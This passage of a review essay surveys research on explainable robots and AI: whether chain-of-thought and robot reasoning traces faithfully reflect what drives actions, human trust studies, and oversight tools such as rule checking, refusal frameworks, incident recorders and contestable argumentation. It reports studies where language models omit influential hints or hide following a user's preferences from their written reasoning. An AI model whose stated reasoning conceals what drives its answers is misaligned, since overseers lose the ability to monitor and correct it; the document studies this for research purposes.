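*Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Daruna, Das and Chernova, 2022) explains the predictions of a household robot that fills gaps in its knowledge graph with a learned embedding. For each prediction, a program trains a small decision tree to imitate the embedding on similar facts. The tree uses chains of links between the two things in the prediction, and templates turn the relevant chains into sentences. If a user asks why the robot is looking for coffee in the refrigerator, the robot might answer that food is kept there and coffee is a food. The user can reply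 that the coffee is in the pantry.

The trees agreed closely with the embedding. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.9 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for an earlier method. Training on all the facts instead of only similar ones lowered the score to 95.2. The program gives an explanation only when the tree and the embedding agree.

The tree shows that a readable pattern can reproduce the embedding's answers, but even perfect agreement would not show that the embedding uses that pattern. In one explanation, the robot says that a washcloth can be used for dusting, that washcloths are used on stalls, that stalls can be mopped and that mopping makes things clean, so dusting may make things clean too. The conclusion is right, but the chain is a strange reason for it, and the embedding may not have relied on that chain.

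The explanations can still help people find errors. Daruna and colleagues corrupted 30% of the facts and retrained the embedding, after which the robot tried to dust with a radio. Eighteen people looked for false facts in the explanations and chose corrections. Their majority answers were right 86.6% of the time. The researchers then corrected that share of the corrupted facts themselves and retrained the embedding, and the robot's successes rose from 187 to 250 out of 500 simulated runs. This shows that corrections at that rate improve behaviour. Testing faithfulness would instead mean correcting only the facts in one explanation and checking whether that prediction changed.

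### Reasoning written by language models

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes on the way to an answer. The answer may not depend on this text, even though it looks like a trace of the model's reasoning. Researchers test whether the text omits influences on the answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

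*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Depending on the model, the reasoning left out an influential hint in 10% to 60% of cases. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Leaving out an influential hint makes the reasoning incomplete. Even when a model mentions the hint, the rest of its reasoning may not have produced the answer.

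Models may disclose the influence of a hint more readily when it appears in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool that returned, for example, the user's emails. When the answers followed the preference, the decision to do so appeared in the reasoning less often if the information came from a tool. This was true of all 15 models, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. A household robot gets much of its information from sensors and memory, so the lower rates may be more relevant to it.

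Written reasoning may be more informative when the model cannot use a piece of information without working it out in the text. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models. Simple hints increased unfaithful answers by 3 to 38 percentage points, the most for GPT-5.5. When the hints took some working out, most models chose the hinted answer hardly more often than they would have without a hint. However, the experiment cannot show whether models failed to decode these hints or were less inclined to follow them.

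Editing the text can also overstate how much the text affects the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) instead alters the network's internal activity at the point where the model states a step, then checks whether the answer changes to the one the altered step implies. This stricter test finds less faithfulness than text editing does. As the tasks got harder, the weaker of two models more often stated steps that did not affect its answer.

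Reading a model's internal activity has not been an easy substitute for making a change and observing the result. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predicting model three tools for interpreting another model's activity, but none improved its predictions of whether editing a prompt would change the other model's behaviour. Anyone with access to that other model can find out by running the edited prompt.

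### Robots that write before they act

Some robot models write a chain of thought before each group of movements, partly so that people can correct the robot by editing the text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested whether such edits work on a simulated arm with ten tasks, such as turning on a stove. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both:

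| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, so the text does influence the arm. But success stayed 38 points below normal, so the reasoning could not fully make up for the instruction. In an earlier run on three other sets of tasks, where language alone did not determine the goal, wrong reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points.

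Speeding up a robot's reasoning can also weaken the link between its stated reasons and its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short and checking how much the action changes. Faithfulness was generally lower when the reasoning ran asynchronously, probably because the text was out of sync with the action.

In driving models, the written reasoning has much less effect. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of them. They kept the camera images fixed and changed the decision in the text, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

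```
effect of meaning  =  change in path after altering the decision
                      - change in path after rewording the text
```

Changing a driving model's reasoning had a small effect on its planned path compared with blanking the cameras. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning barely affected driving plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. A passenger therefore can't assume that a car is slowing down because of a pedestrian just because its display gives that reason.

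Checking a trace for consistency is easier than running such experiments. Foutter and colleagues check five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from it and whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. All five held in only 25% to 61% of cases, depending on the version of the model. In one failure, the stated manoeuvre was to slow down, but the planned path sped up. A genuine inconsistency shows that the trace is not a faithful account of how the model got from scene to action. A trace that passes every check may still be unfaithful, because the model could have computed the path separately and produced text that happens to match.

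The best-scoring version had received rewards for consistency during training. The researchers then tested it on 66 scenes with an artificial hazard, such as a falling cyclist. It responded properly in both its text and its path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for the driving model Alpamayo-1.5. A difference of about two scenes is weak evidence of an improvement.

Under Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition, the scene can influence the action only through the written steps. A car cannot easily meet this standard because it has to see the road to steer. A household robot could come closer if it chose its skill solely by a verdict computed from arguments and used the camera only to guide its movements. Reversing the verdict would then change the skill, but the verdict would not explain how the robot moved its arm.

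## Do people trust and understand a robot better when they see its reasons?

People who hear a robot's reason can seldom reverse the stored verdict and rerun the choice. They usually have to decide on the spot whether to go along with the robot. Studies of how reasons affect people at this point measure different things, and a reason can improve one without changing the others.

Felt trust is the trust people report, usually on a rating scale. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the robot's reliability. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) defines the difference with two probabilities, the robot's real chance of success and the person's estimate of it. If a robot fetches the right medicine 70% of the time, a user who expects 90% over-trusts it and one who expects 50% under-trusts it. Understanding is the ability to explain or predict what the robot does. Joint performance is how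 well the person and the robot do a task together.

A high trust rating does not show that trust is calibrated, because the robot may not deserve it. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) therefore recommends measuring behaviour as well, such as how often people comply with the robot. It also separates trust in a robot as a whole from trust in each of its functions, since a robot might plan routes well but recognise faces badly. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses "justified trust" to mean confidence in a robot that has the abilities people expect of it and tells them enough to understand its behaviour.

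### Arguing with a robot about where to search

The closest test of argumentation on a robot is Azhar and Sklar's *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (2016). Sixty people, 97% of them undergraduates, played a treasure hunt with a robot that searched rooms they could not see. The robot used energy to move, take pictures and send them, so it could not search everywhere. The team won points for identifying treasures and lost points for wrong guesses. Twenty-seven people played with a physical robot and 33 with a simulated one.

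Everyone played with two robots, Mary and Fiona, and half the players started with each. Mary took orders. The player chose which rooms to visit and in what order, and decided alone whether a picture showed a treasure. Fiona shared all three decisions. It made its own plan, compared it with the player's and discussed any conflict before moving.

Fiona stores what it believes and, separately, what it thinks the player believes. The comparison determines which kind of dialogue it starts:

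- If they disagree, Fiona tries to persuade the player.
- If only one of them knows something, the other asks for it.
- If neither knows, they look for an answer together.

An argumentation program searches for arguments for and against each claim, and Fiona may assert only what it can support. The player replies by picking from fixed options. In one game, Fiona wanted to visit rooms 4, 5, 6 and 3, in that order, and the player wanted 3, 4, 6 and 5. The player asked why, Fiona answered that its own route cost less, and the player agreed. If the player had still refused, Fiona would have followed the player's route.

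In the table, F measures the difference between the two robots relative to the variation among the players' results. The study used a strict 1% threshold, so it counted values above about 6.9 (6.6 for some questionnaire measures) as significant.

| Measure | With Fiona | F | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | Longer | 55.33 | Yes |
| Time spent searching | Shorter | 24.25 | Yes |
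| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.32 | Yes |
| Game score | Higher | 15.02 | Yes |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 52.50 | Yes |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 21.36 | Yes |
| Ease of collaboration | Higher | 18.47 | Yes |
| Feeling of success | Mixed | 4.31 | No |
| Effort of communicating | Mixed | 0.71 | No |
| Mental demand | Lower | 0.18 | No |

The score is the most useful of these results because it does not depend on what players reported. But Fiona also had a path planner for comparing routes, whereas Mary's players had to work from a map without distances. The planner alone could explain the shorter routes and part of the higher score. A third robot that proposed the same route as Fiona without discussing it would have separated the effect of the planner from that of the arguments.

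Azhar and Sklar had expected arguing to take more effort than giving orders, and were surprised to find no significant difference in effort or mental demand. The result for how successful players felt is less clear. Its F of 4.31 would pass the more common 5% threshold, but the two groups' ratings differed in opposite directions. Players with physical robots felt slightly more successful with Mary, although they scored more points with Fiona.

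The trust comparison treats 360 answers from 60 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It also covers only how much players felt they trusted the robot. The study did not vary the quality of Fiona's advice, so it cannot show whether players would have trusted the robot less if its routes had been bad. Similarly, players said how well they thought they had understood the task, but were not tested on whether they could predict what the robot would do.

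### Watching a robot open a bottle

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) did test prediction. Its robot opens medicine bottles, some of which have safety caps that need a push or a pinch. A camera cannot measure the force, so the robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. A neural network predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper. A symbolic planner predicts it from a graph of the task, in which some nodes divide the task into parts and others represent alternatives. A third program combines the two predictions.

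The researchers showed 150 students two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group of 30 saw only the videos. Three other groups also saw a live display of the planner's graph, of the forces, or of both, and the last group read a short text afterwards. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without any explanation and predicted each action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

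| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Graph and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Graph | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Students who saw the graph, with or without the forces, gave significantly higher trust ratings and better predictions than those who saw no explanation. The force display alone had no significant effect on either. The text improved predictions but not trust, so people can understand a robot better without trusting it more.

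This does not show that graphs work better than words, because the graph showed every action as it happened, while the text listed the main actions only after the video had ended. The researchers wrote that text, which included actions such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. Neither the graph nor the text explained why a push was necessary.

The evidence is also firmer for understanding than for trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the usual (Bonferroni) correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. The two groups that saw the graph made better predictions, and those differences remain significant after the correction, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004. The differences in trust do not, as their smallest p-value is 0.019. All five groups had watched the same success and the same failure, so any real difference in their trust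 came from the explanations and not from the robot's record.

The explanations that raised trust most did not match the components that mattered most for performance. The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles. Combining the graph and the neural network produced significantly more successes than using either alone, and neither was significantly better than the other overall. On the bottle with a pinch lock, the neural network did better than the graph. Yet adding the force display to the graph raised the average trust rating by only 0.7 points. A designer who chose displays for their effect on trust would leave out the forces, and so would omit much of what determines how the robot handles a difficult cap.

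### Modelling the listener

A reason is more likely to help if it addresses something the listener doubts. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, describe a program that estimates what its partner believes from the arguments they exchange. It starts with several possible views of the matter, all equally probable. After an argument with probability p, it updates the probability P(m) of each view m:

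```
m agrees with the argument:   new P(m) = p × P(m) / (total P of agreeing views)
m does not agree:             new P(m) = (1 - p) × P(m) / (total P of the others)
```

For the partner's arguments, p is how certain the partner sounds. For the program's own arguments, p comes from how much the partner trusts them. The program adjusts that figure with a curve from psychology, because people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

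Suppose there are four views, each with a probability of 0.25, and the program makes an argument that agrees only with the first. The partner's trust in it is 0.6, which the curve turns into 0.62. The first view's probability rises to 0.62 and the others fall to about 0.13 each. The partner then replies with an argument that agrees only with the third and fourth views, and the certainty of this reply is 0.9. Those two views rise to 0.45 each, and the first falls to 0.08.

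Each update sets the total for the agreeing views to p, whatever it was before. Two equally convincing arguments for the same view therefore count no more than one, and a weak argument can make the program less sure that its partner holds the view the argument supports.

In the user study, a chat assistant discussed whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. The analysis covered 143 people, who chose their counterarguments from a list and stopped after two or three rounds. After each round, they ranked four views by how likely each seemed. In 55% of cases, the correlation between their ranking and the program's was at least 0.75, compared with 46% to 50% for simpler methods. A random ranking of four views would reach that level about 17% of the time, so the program's rankings did reflect some information about what people thought.

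Average trust in the assistant's arguments rose from 0.51 to 0.63 among people who stopped after two rounds, and from 0.51 to 0.66 among those who went on to a third. But every participant talked to an assistant that modelled its partner, so the study does not show whether the modelling caused the rise. The later arguments may have been better, or people may have grown used to the assistant.

### Refusals and spoken reasons

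The household robot that keeps A's secret has to refuse a request, which is a harder test of trust than suggesting a route. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a refusal in a firefighting game with 38 players. Halfway through, the robot declines to help the player because it is helping somebody leave the building, which the player cannot see. Half the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. In both versions it became available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game:

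| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving the reason barely reduced the drop in trust after the refusal, but trust then recovered almost completely, and the difference between the groups at the end was significant. Results were less encouraging on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are too similar to show that the reason helped.

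Both messages were scripted, not generated from an argument, a graph or a language model. The reason was also longer and more polite than "I'm busy", which may explain some of its effect. But an online study in *REX* (2024) also suggests that the content matters. People gave higher trust and satisfaction scores when a robot explained its reasoning about a conflict and its solution than when it only named the type of conflict.

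Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, used language models to generate a small delivery robot's explanations of its route. One model captions the camera image. A second, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turns the caption and a summary of the important parts of the image into a sentence. The prompt requires the sentence to end with a "random suitable rerouting phrase", but GPT-3.5 Turbo never receives the planned path, so the phrase can match the planner's reason only by chance. Of the 30 students and faculty members, 67% said the explanations increased their trust and 73% said the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, although at best they had learned what the camera captured. The explanations took about 20 seconds to appear on average, by which time the robot could have passed the obstacle.

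Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, gave their language model access to the planned route. A four-legged robot guided 12 people along a hallway while Claude Haiku 4.5 described what was happening in eight words or fewer. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. They compared three levels of detail:

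| What the model received | Time between messages | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over a longer period, and route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Participants were most satisfied with the middle level, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only its lead over the most frequent messages was significant. Its trust rating was higher than that of the most frequent messages (3.81 against 3.49), but this difference was not significant after the correction. The most frequent messages also used more camera images, so the study cannot show which of the two changes people disliked. Sighted participants found these messages excessive, while the two blind or visually impaired participants reported no overload, so results from sighted people in eye masks may be a poor guide to what the robot's intended users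 want.

People's trust and their satisfaction with the explanations had a correlation of 0.95. Young and colleagues conclude that improving explanations is critical for increasing trust. But people answered both sets of questions at the same time, so a single good or bad impression of the robot could have produced both sets of answers.

### When the robot is wrong

The guide robot sometimes announced a turn that did not exist, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams it had not detected. The two blind or visually impaired participants still trusted its comments more because they sounded definite, and one said "it wasn't guessing". A language model can sound just as definite when it is wrong, and Mazzola and colleagues warn about convincing language with misleading content.

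People can feel more trust in a robot even when they know about its errors. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants reported more trust after a robot admitted its errors and apologised. Even an honest apology does not make the robot's next answer more reliable. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), ratings of a bathing robot's reliability and competence fell after its first mistakes, then returned almost to their original level while the robot kept making mistakes. People may have judged these mistakes to be minor.

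In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what people would do when a robot contradicts them. They showed 176 people a video in which a robot tells its user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembers 5 p.m. In one version, the robot only states the time. In the other, it gives a detailed explanation with system records, including a change made from an iPad through the family's shared account. The robot's wording was scripted. Participants imagined themselves as the user and decided what to do. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's.

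The explanation had a large effect on what people thought had happened. The share who blamed the user, for example for remembering the wrong time, was 50% without it and 22% with it, while the share who thought that somebody else had changed the record was 5% without it and 35% with it. The explanation had much less effect on their decisions. Without it, 73% followed the robot, compared with 63% with it, and the difference was not significant. Some people who suspected that the robot was faulty or had been tampered with would still have taken the medication when it told them to. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the video does not show which time was right, but anyone who suspects that a record has changed should check the prescription first.

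Reasons can also help people make decisions when a robot is faulty. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment with two robots that checked locations for danger, one that was always right and one with a faulty camera. Some participants received no explanation, while others heard how confident the robot was or what its sensors had detected. With the faulty robot, participants who received better explanations tended to make better decisions. These explanations came from a probabilistic model and sensor readings, not from arguments. They probably helped because a person who knows that a warning is based only on the camera has reason to doubt it.

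In the study by Daruna and colleagues, the people who corrected the household robot's knowledge graph also used explanations to find errors, but they had been told to look for false facts. A resident who asks why the robot is dusting with a radio may also use the explanation to find an error, but a resident who hears a plausible reason probably won't check it.

A robot could prompt people to look for errors by giving reasons against its own conclusion. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance on AI advice compared with explanations that only supported the advice. The paper proposes showing counter-explanations when a user's trust is high. This should suit a robot that uses structured argumentation, because it has already built the opposing arguments. The rescue robot BOB, for example, could explain that it is taking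 a man to hospital because his fracture is open, and add that one of its records shows no free bed. In the published dialogue, Fiona gave only the argument for its own route.

Evidence that people can check may help too. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that apologies repaired trust only partly, mostly improving how people felt about the communication and doing less for their beliefs about the robot's competence. On tasks that involved information, trust recovered more when the robot gave a confidence score, let people verify the result or showed evidence such as a photograph of its workspace. The paper also recommends that a robot ask for human confirmation after repeated errors. This is safer than trying to restore trust with words, because trust should recover only if the robot has become reliable again.

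### How far the evidence goes

Seeing a robot's reasons probably helps people predict what it will do, and often makes them feel more trust in it. There is much less evidence that reasons help people match their trust to how reliable the robot is. Fiona is the only robot in these studies whose reasons came from a formal argumentation program, and its example dialogue contains only one argument, which is about the cost of a route. Nobody has tested whether patients and caregivers would understand the frailty-assessment robot's networks of weighted arguments, or consider its decisions fair.

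The studies also rarely check whether a robot's explanations match its internal reasoning. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies of whether robots can work out what people believe and want, or whether people attribute such abilities to robots. None of the eight checked this match, and only two reported at least 100 participants.

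Most of the larger studies used videos or a chat assistant, while those in which people worked with a robot had 12 to 60 participants. The sessions were also short. Webb and colleagues' game took about 20 minutes, and Azhar and Sklar paid their participants for an hour. After a month with a robot at home, people might learn which of its reasons to doubt, or they might stop paying attention to its reasons. Short sessions with students who are curious about a new robot cannot show which is more likely, particularly for older patients who depend on one.

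A better experiment would give some people a reliable robot and others an unreliable one, and show half of each group the arguments behind the robot's advice. All the robots should offer the same kind of help, so that the effect of a planner isn't mistaken for the effect of a dialogue. If the arguments helped people judge when to trust the robot, those who saw them would follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. If they followed both more often, the arguments would only have made the robot more persuasive.

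## What can an overseer do with inspectable reasons?

An overseer has more time and more power than a resident, who usually has a few seconds to accept or reject a robot's reason. The overseer may be an engineer who approves the rules, a nurse who supervises a ward robot, an accident investigator, or a patient who appeals against a decision. Stored reasons help all of them but are not enough on their own. The engineer also needs test cases, the nurse needs authority to intervene, the investigator needs a reliable record, and the patient needs someone who is obliged to respond.

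### Checking rules before deployment

Reading the rules of the rescue robot BOB is enough to discover that it would leave a severely injured man of 90 kilos where he is. Reading works less well when a failure depends on several rules at once, so an inspector can have a program try every combination of facts. Suppose BOB's treatment of an injured person depends on three yes-or-no facts, which combine in eight ways. The inspector looks for combinations in which BOB adopts no goal for the person, and finds three:

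| Severe injury | Over 80 kilos | Hospital bed free |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a new failure. When the hospital is full, BOB abandons severely injured people of any weight, although it would still send someone with a sprained wrist to a shelter.

Thirty such facts would have over a billion combinations. Model checkers, which engineers also use to verify computer chips, can often cover that many without listing them all. In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used a model checker to verify that a program for an unmanned aircraft chose the most ethical plan available, according to a stored ranking of principles.

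Such a proof assumes that the facts are right and that somebody thought to check the right property. An inspector with the same blind spots as the designer won't look for what the designer missed. For example, the household framework has no rules about health, and an exhaustive check of its four rules would not reveal this gap. One remedy is participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help to develop it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) includes it among the ways to deal with problems in advance. Someone who lives with a smoker might well mention health, though no group will foresee everything.

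### Watching decisions as the robot makes them

A supervisor cannot read every argument a robot builds. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes a program that recommends treatments for a brain tumour. The program is limited to two levels of arguments below each option, partly because more levels would burden users.

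For larger graphs, a program can pick out the links that matter most. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a conclusion's strength would change if a given link became slightly stronger. In their film-rating example, the link from acting has about eight times as much influence as the link from writing. A supervisor could look at only the top few links. But the calculation covers small changes to one link at a time, so it may miss a link that matters only when something else changes too.

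A supervisor can also review fewer decisions. Civit notes that argument strengths are quick to compute, so a robot could work out how a change would affect its later decisions, warn the user and wait for confirmation. Suppose a caregiver lowers the score for "too many people are waiting" so that one patient can repeat a frailty test. The robot could warn that it would now also repeat tests for other patients on busy mornings. Civit plans this as future work, and it depends on the caregiver reading the warning before confirming.

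### Telling a justified refusal from a fault

Refusals need particular attention because a robot that has good grounds for refusing and a robot that has broken down can look the same from outside. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a robot check whether a request is feasible, safe, acceptable under its norms and efficient, in that order. If the request fails a check, the robot refuses and gives its grounds. The grounds determine what evidence it must provide and whether the user can override the refusal:

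| Grounds for refusing | Evidence the robot must give | Can the user override? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | What it tried and what happened | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A safety analysis | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | A safety analysis | No |
| Unsafe for the robot | A safety analysis | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | The norm and the reason for it | Yes |
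| Inefficient | Its other responsibilities and their ranking | In an emergency |

Suppose a robot doesn't bring a sandwich. If it says its battery is empty, the overseer can check the charge, and a reading of 80% suggests a fault. If it says there is no food, its record should show that it looked in the fridge. If it gives no grounds, the overseer should treat the refusal as a fault until there is evidence otherwise. Slavkovik and colleagues expect a justification, unlike an explanation, to also show why the robot could not have decided differently. A robot with an empty battery might fail that test if it was standing next to its charger.

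The rules on overriding are less convincing. Slavkovik and colleagues do not let users override a refusal that protects other people from physical danger, because those people cannot consent to the risk. But users can override an ethical or legal refusal if they understand that they are violating a norm and accept liability. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. Under these rules, a user who accepted liability could make the assistant send them, although the victims have not consented. B could likewise insist on hearing about A's cigarette. It would be better to apply the consent test to norms as well, so that only the person a norm protects can waive it.

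Slavkovik and colleagues have sketched this design but not built it. They note that questioning every command would be inefficient, so the robot needs a way to decide which ones to question. One option they suggest is for the robot to learn this from experience. However, a command that the learned filter let through without questioning would leave no reasons to inspect. An overseer could compensate by logging what the filter does and running the full checks on a random sample of the commands it passed.

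### Investigating after an incident

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes an imaginary forklift with an AI system meant to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise him, and the driver has to brake. The vehicle keeps no record of what went wrong, so the driver cannot tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, poor training data or something else in the system.

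In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder that continuously stores sensor data and the robot's internal state. On a robot with stored reasons, it should also keep the facts, rules and weights as they were at the time, so that investigators can rerun the decision. If they used the current rules, they might be testing a version that someone had already repaired.

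Stored reasons would explain only part of the forklift's failure. They might show that the program did not brake because it had no record of a person ahead, and the camera image would show that a person was there. The investigators would then know that the detector had failed. But the detector is a neural network with no readable reasons, so they would have to test it separately to find out why it missed the person.

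Incidents often follow several changes, and undoing them one at a time can mislead. Suppose the patient in the rehabilitation example falls after the robot pauses her exercise, and investigators want to know why it paused. Since the previous session, she had stumbled, and a therapist had raised the strength of the argument about pain from 0.3 to 0.5. "Pause" has a strength of 0.55, so the robot continues only if "continue" is stronger:

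```
neither change        continue = 0.600    the robot continues
stumble only          continue ≈ 0.505    the robot pauses
stronger pain only    continue ≈ 0.541    the robot pauses
both changes          continue ≈ 0.495    the robot pauses
```

Either change alone was sufficient to make the robot pause, so neither was necessary. If the investigators undo only the stumble, the robot still pauses, and they may wrongly conclude that the stumble made no difference. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) develops sufficient, necessary and counterfactual explanations for changes of this kind. Here the counterfactual explanation has to include both changes, because the robot continues only when both are undone.

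A good record also contains a lot of private information. A recorder in A and B's home would store who smoked, who asked about it and who else was in the room. If the robot gave B its full reasons for refusing, it would reveal the secret. Giving different people different amounts of detail would partly solve this. B could hear the general rule about other people's information, while an independent inspector reads the whole record and tells B only whether the robot applied the rule correctly. The household would still have to trust the inspector. Deleting old records would limit the damage from a leak.

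### Letting people contest a decision

Contestability means that an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed if there is good reason. Leofante and colleagues point out that EU data protection law includes a right to contest certain automated decisions, but most AI systems have no way of handling an objection. They argue that a contestable system needs explanations, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and a way to correct any problems the objection reveals.

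Their example is a program that decides on loans:

```
employed, no career breaks   →  continuous employment
continuous employment        →  loan
no continuous employment     →  no loan
```

Suppose an applicant is turned down because her parental leave counted as a break in continuous employment. She can contest the outcome, or the reasoning behind it, by arguing that parental leave should not count as a break. A regulator could contest the definition of continuous employment without waiting for anyone to apply.

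Common methods of explaining learned models give her less to object to. Scoring the influence of each input would show her that career breaks counted against her, but not how. Finding a change that would have secured the loan would produce the advice to avoid career breaks, which assumes the rule was right.

Argumentation suits this task because the explanation, the objection and the correction can all take the form of arguments. For example, the objection that a career break was parental leave could undercut the inference that the applicant lacked continuous employment. If the bank accepts the objection, the exception stays in the program. This supports the claim by Leofante and colleagues that argumentation is ideally suited to contestability, but not the claim in their title that contestable AI *needs* argumentation. The loan program has three ordinary rules, which a bank could rewrite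 without any theory of attack and defeat. Argumentation is more useful when objections face further objections, as when a caregiver disputes what a patient says. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still have to build complete systems of this kind and argumentation solvers that work at large scale.

### What would have to change?

Someone who wants a different decision may ask what it would take to get it. In the inverse problem, a program starts from the desired ranking of the options and searches for base scores that produce it. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) refines this search by letting the program change only the scores that the designer leaves open and by favoring solutions that change them less in total.

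Suppose the patient in the rehabilitation example wants to pause, when "continue" is ahead by 0.6 to 0.55. If nothing supports or attacks "pause", any one of these changes is enough:

| Score | Now | Needed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score of "pause" | 0.55 | Above 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Base score of "continue" | 0.50 | Below 0.44 | 0.06 |
| The exercise hurts | 0.30 | Above 0.47 | 0.17 |
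| She is steady on her feet | 0.80 | Below 0.63 | 0.17 |

With either of the two smallest changes, she would be declaring one option better or the other worse without giving a reason. With the third, she would be claiming that the exercise hurts more than the robot assumed, and a therapist can check the fourth. The designer should therefore let people change only scores they can dispute with evidence, even if the changes have to be larger.

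This restriction can make the problem much harder. Kampik and colleagues tested their search on random layered graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, where it had to put all three or eight arguments in the last layer into a given order. The search succeeded in 99% to 100% of graphs when it could change every score, 24% to 87% when it could change only scores in the middle layers, and 0% to 3% when it could change only those in the first layer. In a robot, the first layer would often contain the basic facts that a patient is best placed to dispute. The results may overstate the difficulty, because the search can miss solutions and a patient usually wants one option to win, not a complete ranking.

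Sometimes no solution exists. Under the common formulas, for example, two options with the same attackers and supporters cannot swap ranks unless someone changes the options' own scores. Proof that no solution exists would help a patient by showing that she should contest the graph's structure instead of collecting more evidence.

Yin and colleagues change the weights of the links instead of the base scores. A base score reflects how much someone believes an argument, and a link's weight reflects how relevant the argument is. For example, a patient may accept that people are waiting but deny that this matters to her test. Their search found suitable weights in every synthetic graph, but the researchers had set each target halfway between the lowest and highest strengths it could reach, so a solution always existed. Neither study tested whether people could use the results.

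Both programs can also search for changes that nobody has grounds to make. They would work as well for a relative who wanted to leave early as for a patient whose pain the robot had underestimated. Their output shows which scores or links matter, but someone still has to give evidence that a value is wrong.

### Corrections that spread, and people who game the weights

If a correction applies only to one case, the robot may repeat the mistake with the next person. Dejl and colleagues therefore use a language model to build one general graph for each treatment from clinical guidelines. For each patient, the program removes the arguments that do not apply.

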